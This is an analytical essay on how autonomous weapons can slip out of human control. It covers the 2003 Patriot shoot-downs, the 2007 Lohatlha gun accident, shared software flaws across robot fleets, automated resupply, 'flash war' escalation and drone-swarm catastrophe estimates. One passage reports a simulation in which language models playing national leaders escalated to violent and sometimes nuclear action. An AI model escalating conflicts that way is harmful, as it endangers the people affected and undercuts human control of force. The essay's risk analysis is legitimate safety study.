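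On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, coming at them. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew's equipment had sent the aircraft a request for identification and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen instantly.

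Three minutes passed between the wrong classification and the Tornado's destruction, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That was long enough for someone to question the classification, and the aircraft being one of a pair was a reason to do so. But the Patriot crew had learned in training to react quickly and engage early. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of the state of its communications equipment. The phrase apparently means that the unit was working without its headquarters, not that the weapon was choosing its own targets.

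Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Patriot's shooting down of the Tornado had no single cause. He listed the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, rules of engagement that were too weak to protect friendly aircraft, and the Patriot's very broad criteria for recognising missiles. Those criteria covered missiles from all over the world, but the board of inquiry thought they should have been based on the threat from Iraq.

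After this accident, Patriot units stayed on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it immediately launched a missile, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre reports that investigators could not explain why the missile turned towards the jet.

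Autonomy contributed much more to the second accident, on 2 April, because nobody decided to fire. A person approved the earlier shot at the Tornado, but he did so because a computer had mislabelled the aircraft. Army researchers blamed *automation bias*, meaning too much trust in what the machine reports.

Scharre argues that human control still kept two accidents from becoming many, because people could halt the system once they saw it failing. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. The standby order was meant to correct the problem, yet the second aircraft went down despite it. A day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the danger ended only when the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it.

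He also argues that people protect against mass failure because they are varied. Thousands of identical robots might all make the same mistake, which thousands of soldiers would not. But soldiers with the same training and screens have shared flaws too. Patriot crews had repeatedly "shot down" friendly aircraft in exercises. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that many exercises had already shown how poorly the identification system worked, and that the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

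The two shoot-downs made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, but they were very rare as a share of the opportunities for error. There were 60 batteries in the region and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. A weapon that is right 99.99 per cent of the time would still make 200 mistakes in two million encounters.

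### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at South Africa's Lohatlha training ground, a computerised Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels fired at friendly soldiers and killed nine. The accident soon became known as a case of a robot running amok.

Reports differ widely on how long the firing lasted. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had swung wildly and emptied two 250-round magazines while an officer tried to stop it. A few days later, the defence minister told Parliament that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second (*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, Mail & Guardian, 2007). Guns of this type fire about 1,100 rounds a minute from both barrels together, so emptying the magazines would have taken about 27 seconds, which gives a brave person nearby some chance to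 act. An eighth of a second is too short for anyone to react and allows only two or three shells. That seems few for nine deaths and 15 injuries, even though the guns stood just 20 metres apart, so the minister's figure may be too low.

The army at first investigated a possible software glitch, ITWeb reported that month. Its board of inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. Semono reported in the *Mail & Guardian* that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Technicians had finished repairing the gun just before it fired. ITWeb reported in 2008 that the board and the police had both ruled out software and human negligence. It added that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that this had gone unreported.

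Outsiders cannot check these findings because the army did not release the full report. The Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) describes an opposition party's demand for it, and Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows the party repeating the demand under a later minister. On the public evidence, the loss of control at Lohatlha came from a malfunction and had little to do with autonomy. The incident is still relevant because a rapid-firing gun can do all its damage before an operator or stop command can have any effect.

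### One flaw in a thousand robots

The unreported pin suggests that a shared flaw can be mechanical as well as in software. In Scharre's clearest software example, eight F-22 fighters were on their first deployment across the Pacific when the onboard computers of all eight shut down as they crossed the international date line. The crossing was foreseeable, but nobody had tested how the software would handle it.

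Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and each has a 1 per cent chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the army loses about ten robots a year. It will lose more than 20 in only about one year in 600 or 700, and it will practically never lose all of them. Now suppose a single flaw has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the loss of the whole fleet. The average loss is still ten robots a year, but the army loses all 1,000 in one year out of 100 and none in the others.

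The harm can differ greatly even when the average number of runaway robots is the same. Suppose the army can catch 20 runaway robots before they hurt anyone, and each one beyond the twentieth kills one person. If losses are independent, the expected toll is about one death every few centuries. With the shared flaw, it is 980 deaths in the bad year, or nearly ten a year on average. A safety record would not show the difference in time, because the fleet with the shared flaw would probably have a perfect record for decades.

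Splitting the fleet into ten groups of 100 robots, each running different software with its own 1 per cent annual risk of loss of control, would reduce the expected toll only from 9.8 deaths a year to about eight. The army would almost never lose control of the whole fleet, but it would lose at least one group in about one year in ten, and 100 runaway robots would still overwhelm an army that can catch 20. Getting most of the benefit would require groups of about 20, and few armies would write and maintain 50 versions of the same software.

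### Fuel, ammunition and maintenance

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that military robots cannot cause a catastrophe for long, because they soon stop without fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They conclude that one rogue platform is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophic loss of control. They are more concerned about AI that attacks computer networks, because software can copy itself and needs no ammunition.

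Losing control of a single weapon would surely resemble an industrial accident, and Lohatlha almost literally was one, but industrial accidents can be large. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, and it needed no resupply because the poison was already in the plant's tanks.

A large stock of explosive drones could also do serious harm without resupply, because each drone already carries everything it needs for its only attack. If a shared flaw launched 10,000 of them at a nearby town, a fifth got through and each of those killed one person, 2,000 people would die within the hour. The need for supplies would prevent only a second wave. Drones that can recharge themselves could also operate for much longer than one battery charge allows. Turchin estimates that a drone with solar cells might cover about 10 kilometres a day, resting most of the time, and could roam a former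 battlefield for years.

Automating resupply would remove a human check on runaway robots. At present soldiers charge the batteries and attach the explosives, and each time they can refuse or notice that something is wrong. An automated depot would keep supplying a runaway fleet until someone cut the depot's power or its stores ran out. Armies have good reasons to want such depots, since supply troops are easy targets. But if the rest of a force is automated, the ammunition store may be the best place to keep human control, because a delay of a few minutes does less harm there than in the middle of an attack.

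How much limited supplies would reduce the harm also depends on who controls the robots. A faulty drone has only the supplies it carries. A state that hijacks an enemy's drones and lands them can refuel and rearm them, and a general who turns his robots on the government may already control the supply depot.

### Escalation between states

A runaway weapon can also start a fight that other weapons continue. Supply limits on the lost robot are then almost irrelevant, because forces still under control do most of the killing. For example, an army might send the reusable drone in Scharre's comparison to patrol a tense border before any war. If the drone met a hostile radar and attacked, it would in effect open hostilities without a human decision to do so.

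Scharre fears a "flash war", in which autonomous forces on both sides react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. The idea comes from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Investigators still dispute what set it off. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt both sides in a war.

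His most hopeful example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a new warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged that a real attack would involve more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The case supports keeping people in such decisions, although a different officer might have passed on the alarm.

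Software that advises commanders may not be as cautious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models took violent or even nuclear action on rare occasions. The games had no real consequences, and the designers had included nuclear action among the choices, so the results cannot show how often models would take such action in real crises.

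Governments have sometimes shown restraint after losing uncrewed aircraft. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. A runaway drone that killed a hundred soldiers would put much more pressure on the other side to retaliate, especially if its owner could not prove that the attack was an accident.

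### Could it become a global catastrophe?

Turchin sets out what would have to be true for drone swarms to threaten humanity as a whole:

- Drones cost less than 10 dollars each, and perhaps less than one dollar.
- They can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly on board larger drones.
- They can get through defences and outnumber their targets.
- Superintelligent AI arrives at least several years after drones get good, small onboard AI. Otherwise it would be the bigger danger.
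- Somebody builds huge numbers of them, and then a war, a cyberattack or a mistaken command turns them on civilians.

Turchin calculates the price limit by rounding the world's population up to 10 billion and assuming that each drone kills one person. At 30 dollars each, the price of a small camera drone in 2018, enough drones for everyone would cost 300 billion dollars. He thinks a superpower would spend at most 100 billion on such a weapon, which allows 10 dollars per drone. He expects mass production to lower the price to about 1.30 dollars, based on the rule that a thousandfold increase in production cuts unit cost to a seventh.

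These assumptions overstate the danger from the drones. A 30-dollar camera drone has no weapon and cannot recognise a person by itself. The onboard computer alone may cost more than the budget allows. Nvidia cut the price of its small Jetson kit for robots to 249 dollars in December 2024, and that was considered cheap. Turchin also relied on a forecast that 67 million consumer drones would be sold in 2021. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) puts actual sales in 2020 at about five million.

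Turchin puts the risk of human extinction by drone swarm at about 1 per cent. He gives no calculation or time period, and says only that the necessary events are possible but far from certain. A figure like this is not very informative, because it varies greatly with the probability assigned to each of his five conditions. If each has a 40 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 1 per cent. At 20 per cent each, it is 0.03 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is nearly 8 per cent. Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closest to the truth, and the conditions are not independent anyway, since an arms race would make both low prices and large stockpiles more likely. The figure is best read as Turchin's judgement that extinction by drone swarm is unlikely but deserves some attention.

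Even experts with a lot of data have misjudged risks by more than this. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about one in 100,000, and its engineers put it at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times in all, and two were lost.

Maas and colleagues consider whether autonomous weapons could cause at least one million deaths within a few years across several regions, a much lower bar than extinction. They conclude that this is unlikely in the near term, but give no probability. Their doubts about drones concern cost and supply. They consider AI use around nuclear weapons a considerably greater danger.

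Maas and colleagues discuss a cost estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who assumed that drones cost 100 dollars each and that half of them succeed, then doubled the total to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost 40 million dollars. Maas and colleagues note that a single American nuclear bomb costs about 5 million dollars, excluding the aircraft to drop it, and a Minuteman missile with three warheads about 48.5 million. They infer that drones would be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. A state with nuclear weapons therefore has little reason to build drones for mass killing. The comparison is less reassuring about loss of control, because a runaway fleet would consist of drones that an army had already bought for ordinary fighting.

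Their evidence on supply is out of date. They cite a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. It budgeted roughly 2.6 billion dollars, or a little under 600 dollars per drone. American drones cost more. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, announced in December 2025, planned to buy 30,000 in its first phase in 2026 at about 5,000 dollars each, and later 150,000 at about 2,300 dollars each.

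Armies now buy attack drones by the million, but at prices far above Turchin's limit. A fleet of 10 billion drones would cost nearly 6 trillion dollars at the Ukrainian price, which by Turchin's reasoning is too expensive to make extinction feasible. But under Aguirre's assumptions, enough drones to kill a million people would cost about 2.3 billion dollars at the same price, which several dozen governments could afford.

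However, Aguirre's success rate is too high for drones of this kind. The research institute RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, even though trained pilots steered most of them. Many that do arrive kill nobody. Most have a range of less than about 20 kilometres, so a fleet that escaped control would threaten people near the front rather than a distant city. More importantly, most of the millions of drones in Ukraine need a pilot, so they could not escape control in large numbers. The worst case depends on how many autonomous drones running the same software are armed and ready at the same moment, and no army publishes that number.
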